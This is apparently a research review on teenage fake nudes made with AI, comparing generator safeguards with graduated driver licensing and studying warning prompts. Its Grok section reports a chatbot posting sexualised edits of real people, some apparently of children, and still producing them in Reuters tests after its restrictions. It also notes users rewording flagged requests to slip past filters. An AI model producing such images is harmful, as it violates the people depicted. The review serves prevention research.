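Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, in *Association of Graduated Driver Licensing With Driver, Non-Driver, and Total Fatalities*, used US data on traffic deaths from 1995 to 2012 to test whether graduated licensing reduces deaths among teenage drivers but increases them among teenage passengers, pedestrians and cyclists. At age 16, driver deaths were 19% lower and total traffic deaths 11% lower under graduated licensing, with no significant rise among passengers, pedestrians or cyclists. Strong programmes were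 associated with a 17% fall in total deaths, and weak ones with a 6% fall that could be due to chance. At 17, total deaths did not change, but deaths of pedestrians and cyclists were 21% higher under graduated licensing, a result of borderline statistical significance.

### Whether some of the risk moves to age 18

The most serious challenge to graduated licensing is evidence of higher fatal crash rates at 18, when the rules end in most states. Masten, Foss and Marshall analysed fatal crashes in all 50 states and Washington, DC from 1986 to 2007, and the State of Connecticut's *Journal of the American Medical Association Issues Report* (2011) reproduces their summary. Under programmes that limited both night driving and passengers, the fatal crash rate was 26% lower at age 16 but 12% higher at 18. For ages 16 to 19 together it was 3% lower, with a confidence interval from 8% lower to 3% higher,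 so the analysis did not show that strong programmes saved lives over the teenage years as a whole.

One possible explanation is that the rules postpone the dangerous first months of driving until after teenagers turn 18. Another, discussed in *Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults ages 18-20*, is that some teenagers wait until 18 to get a licence because the rules no longer apply. These drivers may be less prepared. *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2022) found that applicants aged 16 and 17, who had to complete the full programme, did better in licence tests than exempt applicants aged 18 to 24.

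Curry, Foss and Williams (2017), in *Graduated Driver Licensing for Older Novice Drivers*, reply that the evidence is mixed and that more recent studies have found no harm at 18. Foss had also worked on the 2011 analysis, which called for replication. Curry and colleagues add that about a third of Americans get their first licence at 18 or later, mainly because they have no car or cannot afford one. Weast also concludes that the latest studies find no increase in crashes among older teenagers.

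The evidence now mostly favours critics of the 2011 finding. The finding is even less well supported for passenger limits, because the 2011 analysis judged whole programmes. Chaudhary and colleagues found no measurable rise in crashes at 18 and 19 in the three states they studied. In NHTSA's pooled data, 18-year-olds had 6% fewer crashes with passengers where a one-passenger limit applied to younger drivers.

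New Jersey avoids the sudden change at 18 by applying its full rules to all new drivers under 21. Crashes among 18-year-olds there fell by 10% after the system began in 2001, though the study could not separate those who had just got a licence from the rest.

### Parents do most of the enforcing

Passenger limits reduce trips with young passengers even though many teenagers break them. Before California's law, teenagers reported a median of 59 unsupervised trips with young passengers in their first six months of driving, compared with 15 afterwards. In a survey that Zhu and colleagues cite, 49% of California teenagers had adapted to the limit by driving alone and 44% by riding with a parent or older adult, while 31% admitted breaking it. In New Zealand, a third of young drivers in one survey broke the passenger rule at least weekly.

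Police have little to do with whether new drivers follow passenger limits. In discussion groups that Chaudhary and colleagues held, officers said the limit was hard to enforce, and parents admitted to ignoring it when they knew the passengers. Curry and colleagues attribute compliance to most new drivers' willingness to follow the rules and to their parents' efforts. NHTSA gives passenger limits five stars for effectiveness and police enforcement of graduated licensing two.

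Parents seem to need a law to help them limit passengers, though. Before California's limit, 14% of parents said they did not let their teenager drive young passengers in the first six months, compared with 50% once the law was in force. Iowa lets parents waive its limit, and Reyes and colleagues found that only 23% kept it. Drivers with the limit did not crash less than those without it, but this is weak evidence about whether the limit works, because parents chose who had it. Parents who expected trouble might have been more likely to keep it. The records do not clearly support that explanation, since parents kept the limit for only 15% of teenagers who already had a crash or conviction, and for 23% of the rest.

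Studies of devices that monitor driving have shown more precisely how to involve parents. In a randomised trial that Weast describes, immediate feedback to teenagers reduced risky driving only when parents also received feedback. In an IIHS study, teenagers consistently sped less only when the car alerted them first, they believed that slowing down would keep the speeding off their parents' report, and their parents did receive reports of speeding. Under these conditions, teenagers could correct their speed in private and had a reason to do so.

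### How far the analogy with AI tools holds

The most useful idea for AI tools is to restrict the setting rather than the person. A passenger limit works without anyone having to predict which 16-year-olds are reckless, which researchers have struggled to do, and without the driver having to resist friends in the moment. The nearest equivalent in a generator is a limit on features that bring in an audience, such as group chats or public feeds. A company could separate these from riskier functions, like editing photos of real people, without restricting private use. The benefit would probably be smaller than on the road, where friends can also cause crashes by distracting the driver.

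Staged access may also carry over to generators. New drivers improve with practice, and in Iowa their crashes fell from 9.2 to 6.7 per thousand drivers a month between the first and second half-year of solo driving. But none of the road research suggests that practice with an image editor would make a teenager more careful with a classmate's photo, so stages for generators would have to follow age more than experience. They suit requests that are acceptable from an adult but risky for a beginner, not a fake nude of a classmate, which is unacceptable at any stage. If a company lifts limits with age, the dispute over 18-year-old drivers is a reason to lift them gradually and check what users do afterwards.

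Much of what makes the driving rule enforceable is missing online. A driving licence carries a birth date that an official has checked, whereas many online accounts rely on the age the user types in. A parent can see who gets into the car, but a generator receives only a prompt and perhaps a picture, so it cannot detect friends who are watching the user's screen. Parental controls on chatbots resemble Iowa's optional limit more than California's compulsory one, because they depend on a parent choosing to use them.

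The effect of an AI safeguard would also be harder to evaluate. States adopted passenger limits at different times, and police everywhere already recorded crashes. A company could introduce a safeguard in some regions before others, but there would be no comparable record of harm, because many victims of a fake image never report it or never learn that it exists.

Passenger limits differ most from safeguards on AI generators in what teenagers do instead. Most California teenagers who gave up driving their friends drove alone or rode with an adult, both of which are safer. Chaudhary and colleagues cite a calculation that limits would prevent about 290 deaths a year in the United States even if every passenger aged 16 to 19 responded by driving separately. But a teenager who is blocked on one generator can open another, or a nudify app, in seconds.

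## Fake nudes of classmates made with AI

Two school cases in the autumn of 2023, one in Spain and one in the United States, brought nudify apps to wide attention. Since then, researchers have surveyed teenagers about how common fake nudes are and asked a small number of people, mostly adults, why they made them.

### Almendralejo and Westfield

In September 2023, boys at a secondary school in Almendralejo, a town in south-west Spain, made fake nudes of dozens of girls at their school. *AI altered explicit imagery abuse* (G. Lorca and Puente-Bienvenido, 2026) identifies the tool as ClothOff, a nudify app that the boys used through a Telegram bot. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the boys started from ordinary clothed photos of the girls and that the fake images circulated in pupils' messaging groups. In 2024 a youth court in Badajoz gave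 15 pupils a year's probation and ordered them to attend classes on gender equality and the responsible use of technology.

A month later, boys at Westfield High School in New Jersey used a nudify app to make explicit images of more than 30 girls, using faces from the girls' social media photos, as Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) recounts. According to press reports, the images spread through group chats. The school temporarily suspended one boy, and the girls said it was humiliating to have to sit in class with the boys responsible. One of the girls, then 14, campaigned with her mother for new laws. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish such images without the consent of the person shown.

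Common Sense Media refers to similar incidents in dozens of American schools. G. Lorca and Puente-Bienvenido list press reports from León, Barcelona, Seville, Zaragoza, Huelva and Palma, in which boys mostly targeted girls. Some of the boys were under 14, too young to be held criminally responsible under Spanish law. Schools have also punished victims. A Louisiana middle school expelled a girl for starting a fight with a boy she accused of making fake nudes of her and her friends.

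### Photo, request, image, sharing

The boys in Westfield made the fakes from photos that the girls had posted, which they could get without contacting the girls. Making an account private gives little protection from classmates, who are often approved followers. In Common Sense Media's survey, 67% of teenagers were at least somewhat worried about appearing in a deepfake, a realistic AI fake of a real person, without their consent. Of those who were worried, 30% had made their accounts private and 14% had stopped posting pictures of themselves.

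Then someone sends the photo to the app with a request. The published accounts of the two cases do not establish whether friends were watching at this point, suggesting names or already waiting for the result. This matters because the laboratory experiments measured how an audience affects a choice while the person is making it. A boy alone in his bedroom may still be thinking about how the group chat will react, in which case he would also be making the request in a peer setting.

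The image appears quickly, and the maker can look at it before anyone else does, so someone who acted only out of curiosity could stop there. For *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, Flynn, Powell and colleagues interviewed ten adults in Australia who had taken part in this kind of abuse, and all ten had both made and shared images. People who kept their images to themselves may have been less willing to come forward, so the interviews do not show how often makers stop before sharing.

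Friends are certainly involved in the last step, sharing the images. Common Sense Media asked 341 teenagers who had shared AI sexual content, or knew someone who had, how it spread. They most often named disappearing social media stories (55%), followed by private group chats (48%) and direct messages (45%), and 37% said people had shared it in person at school. These answers cover all AI sexual content, including pictures of fictional characters, but 44% of the group said some of it showed themselves or people they knew.

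More teenagers knew someone who had shared such content (22%) than someone who had made it (13%). One person can make content that many others share without needing an AI tool. Of the teenagers who had seen AI sexual content, 34% had received it from a friend or someone else they knew. This was more common among those aged 13 and 14 (43%) than among those aged 15 to 17 (29%).

### How teenagers find nudify apps

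The boys in Almendralejo needed only a messaging app with a bot in it. Thorn, an American non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, found few young people who admitted making fake nudes of others. Those who did said the tools were easy to access and that they had learned of them through app stores, search engines and social media.

The adults in the Australian interviews gave similar accounts. One found a website through Google and uploaded a picture, and the site did the rest. Flynn and colleagues add that nudify apps advertise openly on Instagram and X. A 17-year-old boy in Common Sense Media's research said that making this content involves "no hurdles or anything you have to jump over".

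Restricting nudify apps would make it harder for teenagers to switch to them when mainstream generators block a request, which no safeguard inside those generators can do. Common Sense Media wants app stores to remove all nudify apps, and Flynn and colleagues want governments to regulate the tools' availability and advertising. These measures would apply to both teenagers and adults.

### How common it is

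Survey figures range from about 3% to 55%, mainly because the researchers counted different things and recruited their respondents in different ways.

The lowest figure comes from the Czech Republic. *The Phenomenon of Deep Nudes* (2025) reports that 2.77% of 27,336 primary and secondary school pupils (about 760) had used AI to make a deep nude, a realistic nude made from someone's photograph. Boys were 3.56 times as likely as girls to have done so. The survey appears to be the one described in Kopecký, Voráč and colleagues (2024), *Czech pupils and artificial intelligence*. If so, it was an online questionnaire emailed to heads and teachers at every school in the country. The sample is so large that chance error is tiny, but schools decided whether to pass it on, and pupils may hesitate to admit a serious offence in a questionnaire that came from a teacher. The sample also includes children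 younger than 13.

Common Sense Media found that 8% of 1,314 Americans aged 13 to 17 said they had made AI-generated sexual content, including 11% of boys and 4% of girls. The research firm Burson recruited them in late 2025 from panels of people who had signed up for surveys, and weighted the answers to match the US population of that age. The question was much broader than the Czech one because it covered "AI-generated nudes or sexual content", defined to include pictures of people in revealing clothing and of fictional characters.

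A follow-up question about what the content showed went to all 231 teenagers who had made some or knew someone who had. Of these, 63% said it showed themselves or people they knew, and 51% mentioned fictional characters. The answers combine images the respondents had made with images made by people they knew, so we can't tell how many of the 8% had made a nude of a classmate.

Answers varied with the wording of the question even within this survey. In one answer, 8% of all the teenagers said they had made AI sexual content. But when Burson asked those who had seen such content how they had come across it, only 3% chose "I made it myself", which is little more than 1% of all the teenagers surveyed.

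The highest figure, 55.3%, is the share of teenagers who had used a nudification tool on an image of themselves. It comes from Steel (2026), *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents*, which surveyed 557 Americans aged 13 to 17 in January 2025. The paper's opening summary says that 55.3% had made at least one image with such a tool, which could be misread as meaning that more than half of American teenagers had made fake nudes of other people. The results section specifies that the images were of the teenagers themselves. George Mason University's one-page summary of the study, *Prevalence of Generative Artificial Intelligence Sexualized Image Interactions by Adolescents*, also states that 55% "have put their own image into nudification tools".

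So the 55.3% does not measure how many teenagers make fake nudes of classmates, and it is a doubtful estimate of how many make them of themselves. The survey company showed the consent form and the questions to 9,098 parents, and only 967 agreed to let their child take part. Steel acknowledges that these families may differ from the rest. Of the 936 teenagers who went ahead, Steel excluded 264 because they gave an age outside the 13 to 17 range. The panel had selected their families for having a child of that age, which suggests that its information about its members was poor. In Common Sense Media's survey, by contrast, about 4% of the sample said that the AI content they knew of showed themselves.

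G. Lorca and Puente-Bienvenido used the wording closest to the school cases. They asked 1,210 people in Spain aged 16 to 29 whether they had ever used AI or similar tools to make fake intimate or sexual content of people close to them, such as friends or classmates. Of the 358 respondents aged 16 to 19, 6% said yes, or only about 20 people.

| Survey | Who answered | What they had made | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
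| *The Phenomenon of Deep Nudes* (2024 data) | 27,336 Czech primary and secondary pupils | A deep nude | 2.77% |
| G. Lorca and Puente-Bienvenido (2024 data) | 358 people in Spain aged 16 to 19 | Fake sexual content of someone close to them | 6% |
| Common Sense Media (2025 data) | 1,314 Americans aged 13 to 17 | Any AI sexual content, fictional characters included | 8% |
| Steel (2025 data) | 557 Americans aged 13 to 17 | A nudified image of themselves | 55.3% |

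The best available guess is probably that between 3% and 6% of teenagers have made a fake nude of a real person they know. The true figure could be higher, since people under-report offences and the tools have improved since 2024. Even 3% would mean about 30 pupils in a school of 1,000.

Answers to questions about victims show a similar pattern, with one outlier. Common Sense Media cites a 2025 report by Thorn in which 6% of young people had been victims of deepfake nudes. In its own survey, 11% of those who had seen AI sexual content had seen some of themselves. That is about 5% of all respondents, and it may include images they had made themselves. Steel reports that 36.3% of teenagers had had an image made of them without permission, about six times Thorn's figure.

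Cubitt, Logos and colleagues studied a national sample in Australia in *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking* (2026). According to Kate Chaney's *AI now used in one in four cases* (2026), a summary on the MP's website, at least one in 25 of 1,894 people aged 16 to 18 had experienced online sexual victimisation involving AI before turning 18, or had a close friend who had. This result covers abuse by adults as well as by classmates.

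In other surveys, teenagers report what they have heard about. Thorn found in 2023 that 11% of 1,040 minors aged 9 to 17 believed that friends or classmates had used AI to make nudes of other children, and another 10% preferred not to say. Such figures help show how many teenagers know of a case, but hundreds of pupils at the same school can say yes because of one incident.

### Why people make them

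Nobody has yet interviewed a good sample of teenagers who made fake nudes. The most detailed evidence is from the ten Australians, eight of them men, who were 22 to 53 years old and almost 37 on average. Flynn and colleagues found three motives in their accounts: curiosity about the technology, a wish to hurt someone, and the approval of friends. A fourth motive, money, came up only in interviews with victims, four of whom described extortion by people they had met online.

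The accounts of friends' approval closely match the laboratory results. One man said that his friends were in awe of his images and asked how he made them, and that "no one said, 'don't send that'". Another made sexual images of male friends for parties, partly because he enjoyed being the centre of attention, and had some of them printed on T-shirts. The friends in these stories laughed, praised the images or said nothing against them, and the experiments on peer norms found that such reactions matter more than friends' presence alone.

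In Spain, G. Lorca and Puente-Bienvenido asked people to rate possible reasons for their behaviour from 0 to 10, then used a statistical method to find which answers tended to go together. They found two groups of reasons. The first combined seeking attention or trolling with flirting and, more weakly, with the belief that the act was not a problem. The second centred on not having thought about the consequences. The two groups together accounted for 52% of the variation in the answers.

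That result describes patterns among reasons and does not show how common each reason is. Applying it to fake nudes is also a problem because the researchers put these questions to anyone who had reported any form of digital sexual violence, including people who had never made a fake image. A separate question asked why people in general make AI images. Fun and experimenting tended to go together in the answers, as did financial gain and the wish to do harm.

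Seeking attention fits the peer influence explanation well, and acting without thinking fits the impulse control explanation, but neither is specific to teenagers. The Australians who wanted their friends' approval were adults. In the Spanish survey, 15% of people aged 20 to 24 and 14% of those aged 25 to 29 had made fake sexual content of someone close to them, both higher than the share among those aged 16 to 19. Older respondents had had more years in which to do it, but the tools were still fairly new, so this can explain only part of the difference. The evidence does not suggest that people grow out of making fake nudes at 18.

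Curiosity can lead people to make these images even without an audience. Several of the Australians were surprised at how easy it was, and one described the pleasure of finding out what was possible. The interviewees who talked most about curiosity were over 35 and had grown up without such tools, so this motive may be weaker among people who have always had them.

Many teenagers already disapprove of making these images. Of those who had seen AI sexual content, 82% told Common Sense Media that making it without the subject's permission should be illegal, but 23% agreed that it does less harm than real pornography because "no one gets hurt". Girls were more likely than boys to agree strongly that it should be illegal (72% against 57%). If only the friends who find the picture funny react in the group chat, a boy may underestimate how many of his friends would object.

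### When the harm is the purpose

Some cases have little to do with impulse or showing off. Two of the Australians had made images of former partners as revenge. One put the images on fake dating profiles he set up in his former boyfriend's name. The other sent pictures of a former girlfriend to WhatsApp groups at their workplace and to a group that included her daughter, knowing this could hurt her. Both chose their audience for the damage it would do to the victim.

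Among children, the clearest sign of deliberate abuse is blackmail. In bezpecnyinternet.cz's *Čeští žáci v online světě* (2025), a Czech report on pupils' lives online, 68% of children whose photo someone had undressed with AI had also been blackmailed (73% of the boys and 60% of the girls). The figure does not show that the blackmailer used the fake image or was a classmate. G. Lorca and Puente-Bienvenido also mention blackmail and the sale of images as features of the Spanish school cases.

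The Almendralejo and Westfield cases are hard to classify as either impulsive or planned. Published accounts don't show that the boys planned to extort or punish the girls. But making images of dozens of girls meant choosing one photo after another, which is more than a single lapse, even if several boys shared the work. An on-screen question might have stopped the first image, but by the twentieth the boys had presumably already decided to continue.

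Friction and delay are unlikely to stop someone who wants to humiliate a former girlfriend, because they have already considered the consequences and want them. Only a tool that blocks such images, or an app store that does not offer the tool, is likely to help.

### Grok and a public audience

In late December 2025, the social network X made it easy for users to edit other people's photos with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users could reply to a photo with an instruction, and Grok would post the result in the same public thread. Many asked it to put women in bikinis or undress them further. In the school cases, someone had to decide to share the images, but Grok published these itself. Other users could see both the request and the result, and could copy the request, so the feature also showed them what people like them were doing.

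The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 Grok images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. The count includes pictures of people in revealing clothing as well as nudes, so it is not a count of fake nudes like those in the school cases.

On 9 January 2026, X began allowing only paying subscribers to request images in replies. A few days later it said that Grok would no longer let any user edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Reuters reported in February that Grok's public account was no longer posting such images in large numbers. When Reuters reporters, all adults, sent the Grok chatbot clothed photos of themselves and each other, it produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month.

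Reuters' results suggest that X was more effective at keeping the images out of public view than at stopping people from making them. Keeping them out of view still has some value because it takes away the audience, as a passenger limit does for a teenage driver. But X made its changes within days of each other, under heavy government pressure, so the separate effect of each restriction is unknown.

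The ages of the people who made the requests are also unknown, because the Center for Countering Digital Hate counted images and did not identify users. Some were probably teenagers, since X accepts members from the age of 13, but no published data show what share. The Grok case is good evidence that an easy tool with a public audience can produce abuse on a huge scale, but it does not show that teenagers are more drawn to such a tool than adults.

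### The child in the picture

Jiao and colleagues cite the girls in Almendralejo, who never used ClothOff, as an example of a harm that controls on the user cannot address. They coded 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving minors and found that the harm often extended to children who had never used the system. News reports favour dramatic cases, so the proportions may not hold for AI use in general, but the reasoning about Almendralejo does not depend on them.

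An age check provides no information about the person in the photo. An 18-year-old would pass the strictest check and could then upload a picture of a 15-year-old at the same school, and so could an adult stranger. Parental supervision leaves the same gap, because only the parents of the teenager making the picture could switch off image generation.

Age checks could still stop some teenagers from making fake nudes, and could protect those who would upload pictures of themselves, the behaviour that Steel's 55.3% refers to. Steel doubts that the checks would work fully even for that, since many nudify apps are grey-market tools, and argues for starting education before the age of 13. Jiao and colleagues instead recommend checking the consent of the person depicted and restricting what the system will generate. Consent is hard to verify from an uploaded photo, so the simplest way to apply their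 advice is to have the system refuse to undress any real person, whatever the user's age.

When prevention fails, a child shown in a fake nude depends on other people to notice and help. Only 20% of the teenagers in Common Sense Media's survey had discussed AI sexual content with a trusted adult. Among those who had seen such content, 42% said they would feel comfortable talking to a parent about something disturbing, and 13% said the same of a teacher or school counsellor. Of all the teenagers surveyed, 59% said they would be more likely to tell an adult if they knew the adult would understand, and 53% if they knew the adult would not blame them.

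## Prompts that ask users to reconsider before they post

Reconsider prompts are meant for people who act without thinking about the consequences, a reason that came up in the Spanish survey on digital sexual violence. The software detects that a user may be about to do something harmful, shows a message, and lets the user change course or go ahead. Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and others have introduced such messages, and ChatGPT gives a milder caution to teenagers who upload images. The most detailed evidence on whether these prompts work comes from Twitter (now X).

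### Twitter's trial

When a user tried to send an offensive reply, Twitter paused it, showed the text and asked whether the user wanted to review it. The user could then send, edit or delete it. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) tested this prompt in a six-week randomised trial. A language model scored replies in English for threats, sexual harassment and personal attacks. The first time someone wrote a reply above a set score, Twitter randomly assigned them to see prompts or not. The trial included 219,052 users, half in each group, and nobody saw more than two prompts a day.

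Users sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, revised 22% and cancelled 9%. Over the six weeks, people in the prompted group sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies each, compared with 6.20 in the control group. That is 6.4% fewer, or two fewer for every five people. With groups this large, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Katsaros and colleagues compared 100 edited replies with the originals and judged that 37 had become less offensive, usually because the user had removed swearing or an insult. Another 60 were just as offensive, and three were worse. In 18 cases the user had only disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks. The researchers estimate that about 8% of all prompted replies became less offensive. Including the replies that users cancelled, the prompt improved the outcome for roughly one prompted reply in six.

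One likely reason the overall fall was smaller is that most offensive replies never triggered a prompt. Users in the prompted group each wrote roughly two replies that qualified for a prompt, but sent almost six that scored as offensive.

The prompts also seemed to affect later replies. Compared with the control group, 4.3% fewer prompted users wrote a second qualifying reply, and 12.9% fewer wrote a fifth. Of other people's answers to replies that had triggered a prompt, 2.9% were offensive, compared with 3.1% of answers to equivalent replies in the control group.

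The researchers designed the prompt for people in an emotional "hot" state, and expected prompted users to later delete fewer tweets because they would regret fewer. They found no such drop, but users deleted about 18 tweets each during the trial, for various reasons, so a small drop in regretted replies would have been hard to see.

Twitter funded the research and employed all three researchers at the time. They did not report results by age, so the trial cannot show whether teenagers respond more or less than adults.

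### What teenagers intend and expect

*Thinking before posting?* (Van Royen, Poels and colleagues, 2017) tested prompts on 321 adolescents aged 15 and 16. The study measured each participant's intention to harass someone on a social networking site before and after showing a message that encouraged reflection. It tested three types of message, as well as a time delay with no message. The intention to harass fell after all three types of message and after the delay.

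The pause alone may therefore be enough, with the words adding little. Participants may also have given a more acceptable answer when a researcher asked about harassment a second time, which would lower the figures in every condition. One of the messages had a stronger effect on adolescents with a more sensitive behavioural inhibition system, who hold back more readily at signs of punishment or danger, so prompts may have the least effect on the teenagers who most need them.

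Zainab Agha, Pamela Wisniewski and their colleagues have spent several years working with teenagers to design safety "nudges", by which they mean cues that influence a choice without taking it away. In the workshops for *Strike at the Root* (Agha, Badillo-Urquiola and Wisniewski, 2023), teenagers wanted features that made the person causing harm reconsider or face a penalty.

Obajemu, Agha and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Enforcing Good Digital Citizenship*, then asked 21 Americans aged 13 to 17 to criticise finished designs. In one scenario a stranger asked for a home address, and in the other a stranger sent insults and a vulgar image. The teenagers compared three nudges:

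- a plain warning
- a filter that hid the content and told the sender that the recipient would see a censored version
- suggested actions, such as blocking the sender or choosing gentler wording

Overall, 57% of the teenagers ranked the plain warning last. For the person sending the message, 57% preferred the filter. They expected someone who meant harm to dismiss a warning, but thought a mild reminder could be enough for someone who caused harm by accident. Most (81%) wanted the app to stop the harmful message from being sent. The researchers asked what would work on a hypothetical sender, so these are teenagers' predictions about other people.

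Testing the predictions is difficult because a realistic experiment may expose teenagers to the harm that the nudge should prevent. In *Tricky vs. Transparent* (Agha, Park and colleagues, 2024), 20 teenagers aged 13 to 18 advised on how to run such experiments. Most recommended measuring actual behaviour on a realistic imitation of a social network, with some deception so that participants would act naturally.

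Agha (2024), in *Co-Designing and Evaluating Adolescent Online Safety Nudges with Teens*, built such a network and tested nudges on it. Teenagers found them most useful in high-risk situations, such as exposure to explicit content. *Towards Resilience and Autonomy-based Approaches for Adolescents Online Safety* (2025) still listed a controlled comparison of different nudges as future work. This research is good evidence of which designs teenagers would respect, but weak evidence of how much harm those designs would prevent.

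### Warnings on a fake pornography site

The experiment closest to the problem of fake nudes took place on a men's fitness website in Australia. Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues set up the site and placed advertisements on it for an invented pornography site (*Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, 2022). The advertisements promised free access to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. Of the roughly 29,000 visitors, 528 clicked.

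The researchers randomly sent these visitors either straight to the pornography site's landing page or to a full-screen warning first. The warning read, "It's a crime to share sexual images of people who look under 18." It carried the endorsement of Australia's eSafety Commissioner, the national regulator for online safety. One version added a nine-second animation of a man uploading an image and being arrested. Visitors who saw a warning had to leave or confirm that they wanted to continue.

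| Group | Clicked the advertisement | Reached the landing page | Clicked "enter" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 102 | 96 | 61 (60%) |
| Text warning | 177 | 98 | 76 (43%) |
| Animated warning | 249 | 117 | 94 (38%) |

Both warnings produced a statistically significant drop in attempts to enter, and the difference between the two versions could be due to chance. Almost all of the effect came from people who left at the warning. Of those who continued to the landing page, about 80% clicked "enter", compared with 64% of the unwarned visitors who reached it. The warnings seem to have turned away the less determined visitors without changing how keen the others were.

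An earlier experiment by the same group had a similar result. It used an advertisement for "barely legal" pornography, and 73% of unwarned visitors tried to enter the site, compared with 50% of those who saw a message about police monitoring or criminal law.

Nobody could upload a picture in the 2022 experiment, because clicking "enter" led only to a notice about maintenance. Prichard and colleagues accept that some of the men may have wanted free pornography and had no picture to offer, but argue that keeping people away from a site that invites abuse still makes abuse less likely. They could not tell whether the men who left went to another pornography site.

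The participants' ages are also an inference. The researchers advertised to men aged 18 to 22, and calculated from this and their earlier recruitment that most participants were between 18 and 32. They could not recruit minors for legal and ethical reasons, but they expect the results to apply to 15- to 17-year-olds, whose behaviour with sexual images resembles that of adults. That is plausible, though the men were visiting a website, probably alone, while a boy in a group chat may have friends waiting for the picture.

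### Law, harm or friends' opinions

A reconsider prompt can mention the law, the person who would be hurt or what other people think. The best evidence is for mentioning the law, since both fitness-site experiments used legal or police warnings and measured what people did.

Teenagers may be more sceptical of such warnings than adults. Prichard and colleagues cite a doctoral thesis in which adolescents rated the warning "police may be called" as less effective than adults did. The teenagers had good reason to doubt that warning because it concerned legal pornography, whereas the Australian warning accurately described the law. A generator's warning would also need to be accurate. A threat of prosecution would be false for children below the age of criminal responsibility, such as some of the boys in the Spanish school cases.

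A message about fake nudes would most naturally describe the harm to the person pictured, but none of these experiments isolated the effect of doing so. Katsaros and colleagues cite indirect support from an experiment in which a design that encouraged empathy and accountability made bystanders more likely to step in against harassment. Describing the harm could correct some teenagers' belief that AI sexual content hurts nobody, but it might also confirm to someone who wants to humiliate a classmate that the plan will work.

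The laboratory research suggests that peer norms are the most likely to have an effect. Richters, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Effects of Friendship and School Norms on Adolescents’ Defending*, tested their effect on 321 pupils aged 10 to 17 at a German secondary school. Earlier surveys there had shown that pupils underestimated how strongly their peers supported defending victims of bullying.

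The researchers randomly assigned pupils to learn what share of their friends favoured defending victims, what share of the whole school did, or neither. The pupils then responded to two invented cases of cyberbullying. Those who learned their friends' views were more willing to comfort the victim and confront the bully. They also did more of both in the messages they wrote. The school-wide figures had no significant effect, although they showed that more than 90% of pupils supported defending. Neither kind of information made pupils more willing to report the bullying or join an anti-bullying poster campaign.

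This is a problem for a generator, which has no information about who the user's friends are or what they think. It could most easily display a general statement, such as that most people disapprove. *Testing a first online intervention to reduce conformity to cyber aggression* (Bleize, Anschütz and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which some versions of an online lesson included such a statement. The 377 participants, Dutch adolescents with an average age of 13, then joined a scripted chat in which supposed peers approved of nasty behaviour. None of the versions made them less likely to go along with it. The lesson had several other elements, so the experiment did not test the statement by itself, but the result fits the failure of the school-wide figures in Germany.

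A teenager's friends may also approve of the harmful post. Richters and colleagues gave pupils only true information, so they left out pupils whose friends did not support defending victims enough. In a group chat where everyone is asking for the fake nude, an honest report of what friends think would encourage a teenager to post it.

Messaging apps are better placed than generators to influence a group's norms. *The effect of aggressive group norms on young adults’ conformity behavior* describes an experiment in which people aged 16 to 29 imagined an offensive photo, shared without consent, in a WhatsApp group. When the first replies were aggressive, participants were almost twice as likely to expect further aggression from their peers as when they were friendly or funny. A prompt shown to the first person who replies could therefore matter more than one shown to the tenth. However, the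 experiment measured expectations, and a funny first reply may still hurt the person in the photo.

The wording of a warning can encourage people to seek help as well as deter them. In *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking*, Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues varied the warnings on a search engine for the Tor anonymity network, where some people look for child abuse material, and found that the content of the message affected whether people sought help. In the interviews by Obajemu and colleagues, 90% of teenagers wanted nudges to suggest a safe action, and 81% wanted the message to explain why it had appeared. A generator could offer a harmless edit of the same photo, or a line the user could send to friends to get out of the request.

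### Repetition, evasion and annoyance

People get used to warnings. On Twitter, users cancelled 11% of replies the first time they were prompted to reconsider, and a smaller share at each later prompt. They also became more likely to send the text unchanged. A third of the teenagers Obajemu and colleagues interviewed also predicted warning fatigue. One 13-year-old expected teenagers to "get so used to that pop-up" that they would ignore it.

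Users who eventually received five or more prompts had cancelled their first reply about as often as everyone else, so the decline in the prompts' effect did not come only from the most abusive users. Katsaros and colleagues recommend changing the wording and design over time. Showing prompts rarely also helps. In the trial, 63% of users wrote only one qualifying reply in six weeks, so most people in the prompted group saw the message while it was still new. A reminder at every photo upload would lose its effect much faster.

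Many people continue past these prompts. Twitter users posted more than two thirds of prompted replies unchanged, and about half of the men who saw a warning on the fitness site continued past it. Of the teenagers interviewed, 71% thought nudges were easy to ignore. A prompt can still be worth having if it stops some people with little downside, but it cannot be the only barrier to something as damaging as a fake nude.

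Evasion is a greater concern with generators than with social networks. The Twitter users who added asterisks only made the same insult slightly harder to read. If a generator tells users that a request looks harmful and invites them to edit it, some will look for wording that gets the same picture past the filter. A generator should therefore count a reworded version of a flagged request as a second attempt.

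Some teenagers may do the opposite of what an adult message recommends, which psychologists call reactance. In the gambling experiment by Haddad and colleagues, adolescents gave little weight to safe advice from strangers. Richters and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which anti-bullying programmes became much less effective from about age 14. They attribute this to a growing need for independence from adults. Among the teenagers interviewed about nudges, 71% thought that censoring something might make it more attractive.

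The experiments show little sign of a backlash. Only three of the 100 edited replies on Twitter became more offensive, and intentions to post fell after every message that Van Royen and colleagues tested. A warning that named a regulator put off young men who had just clicked on an advertisement for pornography. None of these experiments tested how minors behave in front of friends, whom they could try to impress by defying a warning.

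The last objection is that prompts annoy people who are doing nothing wrong. This was a small problem on Twitter. Independent reviewers judged only 5% of a sample of qualifying replies to be harmless. The prompt reduced offensive replies, and prompted users still posted as many replies in total as the control group.

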